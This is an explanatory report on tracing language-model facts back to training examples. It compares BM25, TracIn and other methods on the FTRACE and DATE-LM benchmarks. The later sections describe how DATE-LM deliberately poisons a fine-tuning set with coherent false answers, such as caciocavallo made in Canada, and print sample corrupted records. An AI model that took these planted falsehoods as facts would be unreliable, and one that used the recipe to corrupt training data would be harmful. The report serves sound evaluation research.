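# Factual attribution in language models: tracing a learned fact to its training examples, and testing the methods with deliberately corrupted facts

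## What does it mean to trace a fact to its training examples?

Factual attribution, or fact tracing, is the task of finding the training examples from which a language model learned a fact it states. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) posed the problem and introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it. An engineer whose model repeats a false claim might use fact tracing to find and delete the text behind it, and a copyright auditor might use it to identify the document that supplied an answer.

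In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that attempt this tracing, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the answers of some factual statements, mixed these with correct statements, and trained language models on the resulting 5,473 examples. They then gave the models prompts from outside the training set. One prompt, "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", produced the answer Canada, though the right answer in their data is Italy. Tracing this error means finding which of the 5,473 examples contributed to it. One candidate is the prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", whose answer the researchers had changed from Italy to Canada. This example is about a cheese and never mentions Ferrero, but it may still be part of the reason for the false answer.

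### What training does to a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces text by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the sequence. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a prompt u followed by a one-token answer y, the loss is −log p(y | u), where p is the probability the model gave to y. The loss on "Canada" is about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, about 0.7 at 0.5, and about 0.01 at 0.99. For a longer training text, the loss is usually the average of this quantity over all the tokens, as in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

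The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, a billion or more in the DATE-LM models). Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a few examples and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An example therefore changes the model through its gradient, which is why many attribution methods compare gradients. If the model already predicts an example's answer with near certainty, the example's gradient is close to zero, so training on it barely changes the model.

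Pretraining uses a very large body of general text and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training on a small, chosen set, here the 5,473 statements. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, one m by r and the other r by n, and only these two are trained. With r = 8, the value used in DATE-LM, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix needs 32,768 trained numbers instead of about 4.2 million. These corrections hold whatever the model learned from the 5,473 statements, separate from any information about Ferrero already in the pretrained parameters.

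An attribution method is a function that takes a training example, a query and the model's parameters, and returns a score for the example's effect on the query. The query is a prompt together with the answer being traced, such as "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" and "Canada". Running the function over the whole training set gives 5,473 scores, and sorting them puts the most likely sources at the top. The scores need not be right, or even depend on the model. BM25, a standard formula from text search, scores examples by the words they share with the query and ignores the parameters. Rankings by similarity of text or of internal representations serve as retrieval baselines. They don't estimate the effect of training on an example.

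### Support and influence

"The examples behind an answer" can mean two things. An example *supports* a fact if it states that fact. An example *influences* an output if training without it would have changed that output. An example often does both, but it can do either without the other.

A pretrained model may already complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii" at a probability of 0.99 before it is fine-tuned on a set containing the sentence "Obama was born in Hawaii". That sentence fully supports the fact but has no influence on the answer, because the fine-tuned model would answer the same way without it. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation. The model had nothing left to learn from the example, so a method that detects traces of learning finds none. Ranking the sentence low is correct if the question is about influence, but a mistake if it is about support.

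Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite case in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters through the 365 million web passages of its pretraining set. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The second-ranked passage for this answer was a reader's comment about a song, under a title that contains both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu", and it does not mention Shumye. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned nothing about him and guessed from the association between the name and the place. If so, a passage that links the two would make the correct answer more likely without stating the fact.

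That reading relies on a method's estimate of influence, since nobody retrained the model without the comment. Chang and colleagues measured influence more directly on a separate collection of Wikipedia sentences. They gave the finished model one extra training step on a single sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. The ten sentences that their own gradient-based method ranked highest raised it by 0.90%, although for about half of the queries none of those ten stated the fact. Adding a training step at the end is different from leaving a sentence out from the start, so this evidence is indirect. It still counts against the idea that the sentences that state a fact are the ones that influence the model most.

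Some training examples imply a fact without stating it. For instance, a model that has learned where Honolulu is can infer from "Obama was born in Honolulu" that he was born in Hawaii. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations behind their benchmark of real facts mostly capture literal statements of a fact, not indirect ones like this.

Researchers differ in whether they look for support or influence, and their terminology is inconsistent. Chang and colleagues reserve the word "attribution" for support and contrast it with "influence". In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) aim to rank the documents that support a response, and they describe influence as a "complementary causal question". *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats causal influence as the whole objective. The right choice depends on the use.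 Support is enough for an auditor who needs a document to inspect, but an engineer who wants to remove a false answer needs influence, because deleting an example that merely states the claim may not change the model's answer.

### Removing an example and training again

Influence has a direct check, and it follows from the definition: take the example out, train again from the same starting point, and compare. This is leave-one-out retraining. If θ stands for the parameters after training on everything and θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything except example z, the influence of z on query q is

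L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ),

the loss on the query without the example minus the loss with it. A positive value means that the example had made the answer more likely.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, defined the effect of a training point as the change that results from retraining the model without it. They called retraining for every point "prohibitively slow" and used an approximation that underlies many later attribution methods. To test it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training points with the largest predicted effect on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a review of the field, similarly concludes that retraining gives the most accurate attribution and can serve as ground truth for small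 models, but is not feasible for large language models.

The Ferrero case shows why. Jiao and colleagues report about 4 GPU hours to fine-tune a model with 1 billion parameters and about 24 for one with 8 billion. At those rates, retraining without each of the 5,473 examples in turn would take a single GPU two and a half years for the smaller model and fifteen for the larger. They timed these runs on a different task with roughly twice as many examples, so about half these totals is a fairer estimate. Even so, these figures are for fine-tuning with LoRA on a tiny data set. Chang and colleagues dismiss the approach as intractable for pretraining, where one run is already expensive.

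Even one retraining per example is not enough, because training involves chance. The starting values of new parameters and the order of the data vary, so two runs on identical data end in slightly different models. That variation can easily hide the effect of one example among thousands. *LoRIF* (2026) therefore repeats the retraining with 50 random seeds. It uses GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, and only 1,024 training sequences, 50 of which are left out one at a time. Each seed requires one full run and 50 runs with a sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences in the same way would take 51,250.

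Leave-one-out also has a limitation that more computation can't fix. If many examples teach the same thing, deleting any one of them changes little, even though together they are the whole cause. This may be true of the cheese example. Other statements in the set also replace Italy with Canada, so the model might well still answer "Canada" without the cheese example.

For both reasons researchers usually delete a group. In a removal test, they delete the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure whether the answer changes. *Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports such a test for four passages, with the top 20, 50 or 100 examples removed and the model retrained from scratch. This requires far less retraining than deleting examples one at a time, but it cannot reveal an influential example that the method ranked near the bottom. The *LoRIF* experiment avoids this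 problem because its 50 sequences were drawn at random before any method had scored them.

The literature uses "counterfactual" in two senses. Koh and Liang use it for a what-if question about the training set, "what would happen if we did not have this training point". Jiao and colleagues use it for a false statement, such as one that places the origin of caciocavallo in Canada. Their "counterfactual rate" combines both meanings, since it measures how often a model still gives the planted false answer after they remove the suspected examples and retrain. From here on, an example with a deliberately changed answer is a *corrupted* example, and the what-if experiment is a *removal test*.

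### Scoring a ranking

Because retraining takes so much computation, most benchmarks grade a ranking against a list of right answers fixed in advance. A supporting example is a training example that the benchmark counts as a right answer for a query (Akyürek and colleagues call it a "proponent"). The benchmark's designer decides which examples get this label, and they need not support the fact in the strict sense. The cheese example contains nothing about Ferrero, but in DATE-LM it is still the kind of example a method should find.

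Two standard measures are recall@k and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Recall@k is the share of a query's supporting examples that appear among the k highest-ranked training examples. MRR is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting example.

Suppose that a method ranks ten training examples for one query, and that the three supporting ones land in places 2, 5 and 9.

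| k | Supporting examples in the top k | Recall@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

The first supporting example is in second place, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. If a second query had a supporting example in first place, the MRR over the two would be (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Moving the other two supporting examples up from places 5 and 9 to places 3 and 4 would raise Recall@5 to 1 and leave the MRR unchanged. A high MRR means that a reader who starts at the top soon finds a supporting example, while recall measures how many of the supporting examples the method found.

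Papers compute Recall@k in different ways. Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues give a query full credit if at least one supporting example appears in the top k. Under that rule, the ranking above scores 1 for any k of 2 or more. The results in DATE-LM fit only the stricter definition, because one method there has an MRR of 0.991 but a Recall@50 of 0.491, which would be impossible if a single hit earned full credit. Recall figures from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

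The stricter definition also limits how high a method can score. When Akyürek and colleagues tested one method on a set of invented facts, 99.5% of its ten highest-ranked examples were supporting ones and its MRR was perfect, but its Recall@10 was 8% because each query had far more than ten supporting examples. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting k separately for each query. If N documents teach a fact, they report Recall@N, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

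## Why not test the methods on true facts?

The obvious way to test fact tracing is to train a model on sentences that state true facts, ask it about those facts, and see whether an attribution method finds the sentences. Akyürek and colleagues did this in 2022 with their benchmark, FTRACE. BM25, the text-search formula that doesn't use the model, beat the attribution methods on real facts. Researchers have since disagreed about whether that result exposes a weakness in the methods or in the test, because a model may have learned true facts before the experiment starts, and sentences that state the same fact tend to share words.

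### From Wikipedia sentences to a benchmark

FTRACE-TREx is the part of FTRACE with real facts. Its training examples come from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts (short article summaries) in which each sentence is labeled with the facts it expresses. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Kenneth Leighton", "plays" and "piano". The labels also include the positions of the subject and object in the sentence.

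Akyürek and colleagues hid either the subject or the object and trained a model to fill the gap. For instance, one sentence mentions a fantasia that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote for piano. Hiding "piano" gives one training example, and hiding "Kenneth Leighton" gives another. About 448,000 sentences produced 1,560,453 examples this way.

The queries come from LAMA, an earlier test of what language models know. LAMA covers triples that also appear in TREx but writes them out with templates, so the query for this fact is "Kenneth Leighton plays ___". FTRACE-TREx has 31,479 queries covering 41 relations. Because both collections use the same triples, the labelling is automatic. A training example counts as a supporting example if its sentence expresses the query's triple. The average query has 83 supporting examples, but this number counts a sentence more than once if it has versions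 with different words hidden. For scoring, Akyürek and colleagues merge the versions and give each sentence the highest score that any of them received, because they want to know whether a method finds the right sentence, regardless of which word was hidden.

Automatic labels can be wrong. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points to a probable error, in which a sentence about a former governor of Taiwan Province is labelled as support for a query about "President of the Executive Yuan" as a legal term in Taiwan. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors of this kind.

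### Selecting facts that the model had to learn

The 2022 experiments used mT5-base, a multilingual model from Google with 580 million parameters. It had seen all of Wikipedia in pretraining, so it already knew some of the answers. Before fine-tuning, the right answer was among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the queries. Fine-tuning on the FTRACE-TREx examples raised this to 47.4%.

To limit the saturation problem, Akyürek and colleagues kept only queries where the right answer was missing from the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and was its first guess afterwards. They ran the main comparison on three random samples of 200 such queries.

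### The candidate set

The study's gradient-based method, TracIn, estimates how much a training step on an example would lower the loss on the query. It uses the gradients of both at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Scoring a few hundred examples for one query took about 15 minutes. At that rate, scoring all 1.56 million would take about a month per query.

Akyürek and colleagues instead gave each method a small candidate set for each query, made up of:

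- every supporting example for the query
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples from the whole training set.

The BM25 picks are hard distractors because they share many words with the query. The same-answer examples are included because attribution methods tend to favour them. Chen and colleagues later found a clear case with TracIn. For the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", the second-ranked example came from a list of US states where something is found, with "Maryland" hidden. It has nothing to do with comptrollers, but it has the same answer and so probably produced a similar gradient.

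A method's score on a candidate set is an upper bound on its score on the full training set, because the candidate set includes every right answer but leaves out nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose a method ranks its first supporting example second among 383 candidates, for a reciprocal rank of 0.5. If 5,000 examples outside the candidate set would have scored higher, the true rank is 5,002 and the reciprocal rank is 0.0002.

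BM25 gets no such help, because the candidates include its top 100 examples from the full training set, and so include the ones that would outrank its first hit. A method that loses to BM25 on the candidates would therefore also lose on the full set, but one that beats it on the candidates might still lose on the full set.

### The 2022 results

Akyürek and colleagues also tested a method called Embed, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them match its representation of the query. They class it as an attribution method, but this report treats it as a retrieval baseline. Their control scores every example with the query's answer 1 and the rest 0. The table shows the results on a scale of 0 to 100.

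| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 60.89 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 62.38 | 57.54 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.56 | 56.02 |
| Embed, pretrained model | 60.59 | 54.91 |
| Embed, fine-tuned model | 64.29 | 57.89 |
| TracIn + Embed, pretrained | 67.66 | 61.59 |
| TracIn + Embed, fine-tuned | 58.52 | 61.72 |
| Same-answer control | 14.50 | 10.32 |

All the methods scored far above the control, so they do more than match answers. BM25 had the highest MRR, even though Akyürek and colleagues had tuned TracIn and Embed extensively and left BM25 at its default settings. BM25 is ahead mostly in how early it ranks the first supporting sentence. The methods find similar shares of the supporting sentences in their top ten results, and adding the TracIn and Embed scores together does slightly better than BM25 on this measure.

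### Shared words and prior knowledge

Akyürek and colleagues name two features of real facts that could put attribution methods at a disadvantage.

The first is lexical overlap, the words that a query and a training example share. FTRACE-TREx's labels depend on finding the subject and the object in the sentence, so a supporting sentence usually contains both names, which also appear in the query and its answer. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and names are often rare. For "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", BM25's top three results were all versions of the sentence about the piano fantasia.

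TracIn's top three for the same query were about Leighton Park School, a priest and sports coach called Kenneth Augustine Bray, and a church on Leighton Road in Ipswich. None of them mentions the composer. The gradient-based method seems to have been matching pieces of the name too, but less successfully. This reading is supported by the fact that both TracIn and Embed worked best when they used only the embedding layer, where the model's first step is to turn each token into a vector. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of Embed's success comes from lexical similarity. They are more cautious about TracIn, because the gradient at that layer also carries information from the rest of the model.

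The second feature is the model's knowledge of the facts before fine-tuning. Selecting facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the model ranked the right answer fourth, the fact counts as unknown, although a little fine-tuning may be enough to move that answer to the top. The model had also seen similar sentences in pretraining, so the influence on its answer may be spread over many texts, with only a weak signal for any one of them.

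However, saturation doesn't fully explain TracIn's scores. If it did, TracIn should do best with checkpoints from the stage in which the model learned the fact, but checkpoints from the other stage did better in both tests. For facts learned in fine-tuning, the pretraining checkpoints gave an MRR 14 points higher. Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts learned in pretraining, for which the fine-tuning checkpoints scored 64.18 and the pretraining checkpoints 54.45. BM25, which doesn't use the model, scored about 77.6 on both sets of facts.

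### Invented facts

FTRACE-Synth, the second part of the benchmark, removes prior knowledge and reduces lexical overlap. Akyürek and colleagues made up 5,000 entities, each identified by a number, and linked them with 37 relations from TREx. The model can't have seen these facts in pretraining, and it can't infer one from another because the links are random.

To reduce the number of shared words, they wrote each entity in four ways. The fourth entity, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". BM25 splits text at spaces, so it treats these as four unrelated words. Each relation also has two phrasings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is". A query might ask where "entity-3300" was written, while a training example with the answer calls it "MMMCCC-entity".

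The training set has 50,000 facts. Each example states two of them, and different pairings and hidden words bring the total to 3,190,000 examples. Each of the 10,000 queries has 62 supporting examples. As expected, mT5-base answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning, and it answered 81% correctly afterwards.

On these facts the ranking of the methods reversed:

| Method | MRR | Share of top ten that is supporting |
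|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| Embed | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| Same-answer control | 36.47 | 30.43 |

BM25's MRR is still high, probably because some of the 62 supporting examples use the same names for the entities as the query. One such example is enough for a first hit. The fall to 52% over the top ten suggests that these easy matches soon run out.

TracIn's lead over BM25 on the synthetic facts is less certain than BM25's win on real facts, because TracIn's perfect score is an upper bound from a few hundred candidates out of more than three million, while BM25's score is exact. TracIn might not stay ahead on the full set. The experiment also gives little reason to prefer gradients over representations, since Embed did almost as well without estimating influence. FTRACE-Synth achieves its control with text that looks nothing like ordinary training data.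 It changes the novelty of the facts, the amount of shared wording and the style of the text all at once, so nobody can tell from these scores which change helped the attribution methods.

### The same test on newer models

Jiao and colleagues repeated the test on real facts in 2025 for DATE-LM, using three newer models, Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models predict the next token instead of filling gaps, so the researchers put an instruction to complete the sentence before each example. They chose 285 facts as queries, included 10 supporting examples for each, and added 5,000 irrelevant examples. The training set has 6,708 examples rather than the expected 7,850, possibly because some sentences support more than one query.

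This set is small enough to score in full, so no candidate set was needed. Each query has only 10 supporting examples, so a perfect ranking would have a Recall@50 of 1. The table gives Recall@50 for BM25, Rep-Sim (a retrieval baseline that compares internal representations), and the best gradient-based method for each model.

| Model | BM25 | Rep-Sim | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
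| Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.120 | 0.226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 |

BM25's score changes from model to model even though BM25 doesn't use the model. This is probably because Jiao and colleagues keep only the queries that a model answers consistently in five runs, so each model has its own set of queries.

BM25 found most of the supporting examples, and no gradient-based method found more than 26%. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, writing that earlier tests are "heavily biased towards detecting lexical overlap", which lets simple methods score well without tracing facts to the training examples that taught them. This is their main reason for building a test with corrupted facts.

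They suggest that the closeness of the texts makes the right examples easy to find for both BM25 and Rep-Sim, but this doesn't fit the Pythia-1B results, where Rep-Sim found only 12%, about half as many as the best gradient-based method. The advantage on that model comes from matching words, not from similarity in general. Their procedure also doesn't check whether a model learned each fact in fine-tuning or already knew it, so prior knowledge may account for some of the low gradient scores, especially for the larger Llama model. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of lexical overlap.

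### How much of BM25's lead comes from matching words?

Chen and colleagues tested how well BM25 finds supporting examples when the queries are reworded. They used a program to rephrase 100 FTRACE-TREx queries and searched a fixed pool of 10,000 training examples with both versions. BM25's top-ranked example was a supporting one 83% of the time with the original queries and 62% with the rephrased ones. The share of supporting examples in the top 25 fell from 49% to 38%.

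Wording therefore matters a good deal, as Jiao and colleagues claim, but BM25 was still far ahead of TracIn after the queries were rephrased. TracIn's top-ranked example was a supporting one for only 19% of the original queries. Much of BM25's remaining accuracy probably came from matching names, because a rephrasing program can change "is a legal term in" but has to keep "Maryland" to preserve the question.

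TracIn's 19% is also consistent with the warning about candidate sets. Chen and colleagues used the settings that Akyürek and colleagues had found best, but their pool was about 20 times larger and consisted mostly of random examples. BM25 reached an F1 score of 0.40 and TracIn 0.02. F1 combines precision (the share of retrieved examples that are supporting) with recall, and is high only if both are high. Prior knowledge may again explain part of TracIn's low score, since these queries came from the whole benchmark and not only from facts learned in fine-tuning.

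Yu and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2026. They used mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Together, these facts have 11,522 supporting examples. Each method ranked the full training set of 1.56 million examples for every fact, and the researchers took the next-best example for each fact in turn until they had 11,522. BM25's selection contained 76% of the supporting examples, compared with between 8% and 28% for the gradient-based methods. The best gradient-based results came from variants that correct for saturation. BM25's lead on real facts therefore doesn't depend on the candidate sets or on facts that the model could already recall.

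### Is matching words a flaw in the test?

It is hard to say that Kenneth Leighton played the piano without naming Leighton or the piano, so shared names are good evidence that two sentences are about the same thing. An auditor who needs a document that supports an answer has good reason to use them. FTRACE-TREx is a reasonable test for that purpose, and BM25's high score on it is fair.

Akyürek and colleagues, however, wanted to identify the examples that caused a particular model to make a particular prediction. They said explicitly that BM25's win doesn't make it the best possible method for this, and offered it as a reference point for how much the other methods could improve. BM25 could not fully solve this problem, because it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on the set.

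The problem is that the labels mark the sentences that state a fact and are the same for every model, so a system that only reads text can do very well. *FASTTRACK* describes such a system. It sorts the training examples into clusters by topic, picks the clusters that match a query, and asks GPT-4 whether each example in them supports the claim. It reached an F1 score of 0.72 on FTRACE-TREx, against 0.40 for BM25, without using any information about the model that had learned the facts. Chen and colleagues consider this a success because they define the task as finding support, but a high score on this benchmark isn't evidence that a method measures influence.

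*TRAK* (2023) makes a similar distinction between "fact tracing" and "behavior tracing". Its gradient-based method did better than TracIn on FTRACE-TREx but worse than BM25, and the paper attributes this result to the benchmark rather than the method. This explanation favors the paper's own method, but it has some independent support. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell less when they retrained the model without the examples BM25 selected than when they retrained it without those selected by the best gradient-based methods.

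True facts are also a weak test because they rarely contradict each other. If every sentence that links Leighton to the piano is accurate, a method can find support by looking for the two names, without checking what the sentence claims about them. Chen and colleagues tried BM25 on VitaminC, a data set built from revisions to Wikipedia, where one passage supports a claim and a nearly identical one refutes it. One claim was that a media company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's first result gave a figure of over 221 million, which supports the claim. Its second gave over 95 million for the same company, which Chen and colleagues count as a contradiction.

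BM25 had an F1 score of 0.55 on this data set, compared with 0.91 for the system that used GPT-4 to read the passages. Word matching can find sentences about a subject, but it has trouble distinguishing sentences that contradict each other. A training set with some deliberately false answers contains such contradictions.

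## How is a training set of correct and corrupted facts built?

Jiao and colleagues made DATE-LM's training set by changing some of the answers in a list of true facts. Their few-sentence description is enough to reconstruct most of the procedure. The main gap is that they never define exactly which training examples count as supporting a query, and every recall figure depends on that definition.

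### The source facts

The facts come from CounterFact, the data set from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). That paper introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact inside a trained model. Researchers test such a method by putting a false statement into the model and checking whether the model then repeats it, so CounterFact pairs each true answer with a false one.

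Each record contains a subject, the correct answer, a plausible but incorrect alternative, and several prompts that ask for the answer, according to *DePass* (2025). For instance, the correct ending of "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is" is Korean, and the alternative is French. A published table of the same kind of data, *counterfact tracing*, includes these records:

| Prompt | True answer | False answer |
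|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | French | English |
| The official religion of Edwin of Northumbria is | Christianity | Islam |
| Toko Yasuda, the | guitar | piano |

The prompts come from templates with a gap for the subject, such as "The mother tongue of {} is". Templates make it easy to produce many prompts, though some prompts, like "Toko Yasuda, the", are barely readable. Every prompt stops just before the answer, which suits a model that predicts the next token. The answers are short, so a program can check whether the model gave the right one.

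DATE-LM keeps the prompts and true answers from CounterFact but changes the false answers. Jiao and colleagues choose one false answer for each true answer and use it in every record with that true answer, whereas CounterFact gives each record its own false answer.

### The recipe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose 20 entities, such as Italy, and collect the prompts whose true answer is one of them.
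2. Hold out 10% of these prompts for testing.
3. For each entity, take half of the remaining examples and replace the answer with another entity, the same one every time.
4. Leave the other half with their true answers.
5. Add 3,000 facts that have nothing to do with the 20 entities.

The training set has 5,473 examples, of which 3,000 are irrelevant. Of the other 2,473, about 1,240 are corrupted and about 1,240 are correct. There should be about 275 held-out prompts. A held-out prompt is used as a query for a model if that model consistently completes it with the planted false answer.

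An average entity has about 124 training examples, 62 of them corrupted. Jiao and colleagues don't report the number for each entity, and it probably varies a good deal, so calculations from these averages are only rough.

The recipe groups prompts by their true answer, regardless of the question. The caciocavallo and Ferrero prompts are both in the Italy group, so a statement about a cheese can count as a source of an error about a person.

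The recipe also doesn't specify whether the researchers kept all the prompts about one subject on the same side of the split. CounterFact has several prompts for each fact, so if DATE-LM includes more than one of them, a held-out prompt might have a near-copy in the training set.

### One pair in the published data

Jiao and colleagues published the training set as *Counterfact*. Each example has a prompt, a response (the answer used in training), the true entity, the replacement entity if there is one, and a type. The table shows how these fields would look for the pair Italy and Canada and for an irrelevant fact.

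| Field | Corrupted | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | Caciocavallo was created in the country of | Gorgonzola was created in the country of | The official religion of Edwin of Northumbria is |
| response | Canada | Italy | Christianity |
| true_entity | Italy | Italy | Christianity |
| counterfactual_entity | Canada | (empty) | (empty) |
| type | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Irrelevant |

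The caciocavallo prompt and its false answer come from the DATE-LM paper. The Edwin prompt is a real CounterFact record, used here as an illustration, and the Gorgonzola prompt is made up to match the caciocavallo one. The empty fields are an assumption, because the data card (the description published with the data) shows only one complete record, which is corrupted.

Every example about the 20 entities has "counterfactual" in its type field, even when its answer is true. To find the corrupted examples, a user of the data has to compare each response with the true entity and keep the examples where they differ.

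### Which way the replacements run

A table in the appendix of the DATE-LM paper lists the 20 pairs of original and corrupted entities. It gives Canada as an original entity and Italy as its replacement, but the caciocavallo example replaces Italy with Canada. The table also gives thriller as the original and opera as the replacement, but in the data card's record, the prompt "Peter Josef von Lindpaintner is known for performing" has opera as its true entity and thriller as its response.

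The column headings are probably swapped. Apart from the two worked examples, the best evidence is the number of different entities in each column. The recipe requires 20 entities with one replacement each. The "Corrupted Entity" column has 20 different names, but the "Original Entity" column has only 17, because Microsoft, Rome and Canada each appear twice. If the headings were right, Microsoft would have two replacements, Google and Apple.

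One sentence in the main text follows the table as printed, giving "Microsoft with Google" as an example of a replacement. It may simply repeat the mistake. The published record is stronger evidence, since it comes from the data itself. With the columns reversed, the pairs are as follows:

| Type | True answer → false answer |
|---|---|
| Countries and continents | Italy → Canada, Australia → Canada, France → Poland, Germany → Greece, Europe → Antarctica |
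| Cities | Moscow → Rome, Vienna → Rome, Chicago → Cairo |
| Companies and organizations | Google → Microsoft, Apple → Microsoft, IBM → Nissan, FIFA → NATO |
| Languages | Tamil → English, Finnish → Hindi |
| Occupations and positions | politician → actor, pope → bishop, goaltender → quarterback, quarterback → goaltender |
| Instruments and genres | guitar → piano, opera → thriller |

Three false answers therefore have two sources each. A model that wrongly answers "Canada" might have learned this from corrupted examples about Italy, Australia, or both. The corruption swaps "quarterback" and "goaltender", so "quarterback" is correct in some training examples and false in others.

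### Why every entity has a single replacement

Jiao and colleagues call the result of their replacements a "coherent but false alternative" to the facts. The replacements have to be coherent because the queries are prompts the model hasn't trained on. The model will get such a prompt wrong in a predictable way only if the corrupted examples teach it something that carries over to new subjects.

A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose that a model can tell when a prompt is about something Italian but can't memorize individual prompts. Half of the Italian examples have the answer Italy and half have Canada. If the model gives Canada a probability of p and Italy 1 − p, its average loss on these examples is

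−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. Training therefore pushes the model toward treating Canada as a serious alternative, even for prompts it has never seen. Now suppose that each corrupted example had a random answer from a list of 50 other countries. The lowest loss would then come from giving Italy a probability of about 0.5 and each of the others about 0.01. Italy would almost always win, and there would be no systematic error to trace.

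A fixed replacement also helps separate planted errors from ordinary ones. If a model ends the Ferrero prompt with "Switzerland", it has made a mistake, but not the one planted in the training data. Jiao and colleagues count a response as counterfactual only if it is the replacement for that entity.

### Random mislabelling as an older test

An older kind of test does use random errors. Researchers give some training examples wrong labels at random, train a model, and check whether an attribution method ranks the mislabelled examples near the top. Koh and Liang ran a test like this on a spam filter in 2017. Jiao and colleagues mention "noisy label detection" as an established way to evaluate attribution methods and cite *dattri* (2024), a software library that provides attribution methods, trained models and reference answers for comparing the methods.

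This older test doesn't need a query. If someone labels an ordinary email as spam, the label conflicts with those of similar emails, and the model may have to memorize the email to predict that label. A method can often detect the wrong label because the email has an unusually large influence on the model's prediction for that same email.

In DATE-LM, a method has to link a training example to a different prompt. The caciocavallo example has to rank high for the Ferrero query and low for a query about, say, Vienna, so noticing that it looks wrong isn't enough. Suppose a method could recognize every corrupted example but couldn't tell which query each one belonged to. On average, its top 50 would contain two or three of the 62 corrupted examples about Italy, for a Recall@50 of about 0.04.

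Results can also depend on which part of an example researchers corrupt. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) runs separate tests with corrupted answers and corrupted rationales, the explanations that go with the answers. One variant of a representation-based method scored 0.976 on corrupted answers and 0.479 on corrupted rationales. DATE-LM covers only the simpler case, a corrupted short answer at the end of the prompt.

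### False answers of the same type

Jiao and colleagues describe the replacement as "a closely related but incorrect entity" in the main text, but as "another randomly selected entity" in the appendix. Both descriptions could be accurate if they drew at random from entities of the same type. A completely random draw would probably have paired some entities of different types, such as Italy and quarterback, and there are no such pairs.

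Replacing a country with another country keeps the corrupted examples similar in form to the rest. If the cheese prompt ended in "quarterback", a method could detect the example as nonsense without linking it to a particular query, and the model would have to learn an answer that doesn't fit the sentence.

A replacement answer isn't always believable, even when it is of the same type as the original. Lindpaintner was a composer born in the 18th century, so "thriller" is an absurd thing for him to perform. Replacing Europe with Antarctica must also produce some strange statements. The corrupted set is therefore a poor imitation of the errors people make in real documents, where a false claim usually has some connection to the truth.

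Testing with corrupted facts instead of true ones largely avoids the problem of prior knowledge that affected FTRACE. A model may have learned from its pretraining data that Ferrero died in Italy, but it is unlikely to have learned that he died in Canada. If it gives that answer after fine-tuning, the cause is probably in the 5,473 examples.

Yu and colleagues deal with the same problem by fine-tuning models only on invented facts, in a benchmark called CATT. The model has no true version of an invented fact in memory, whereas what it already knows about Ferrero conflicts with "Canada". CATT also lets researchers vary one property of the data at a time, and Yu and colleagues found that attribution gets worse when the model can learn the same fact from several documents and when the training set contains distractors. DATE-LM has both features, but in fixed amounts, so researchers can't tell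 from its scores how much each one matters.

### Correct examples as distractors

The correct half of each group makes the task harder. The corrupted and correct examples about Italy share the same templates and kinds of subjects, and differ only in the answer. A method that finds text about Italian things will therefore find both halves.

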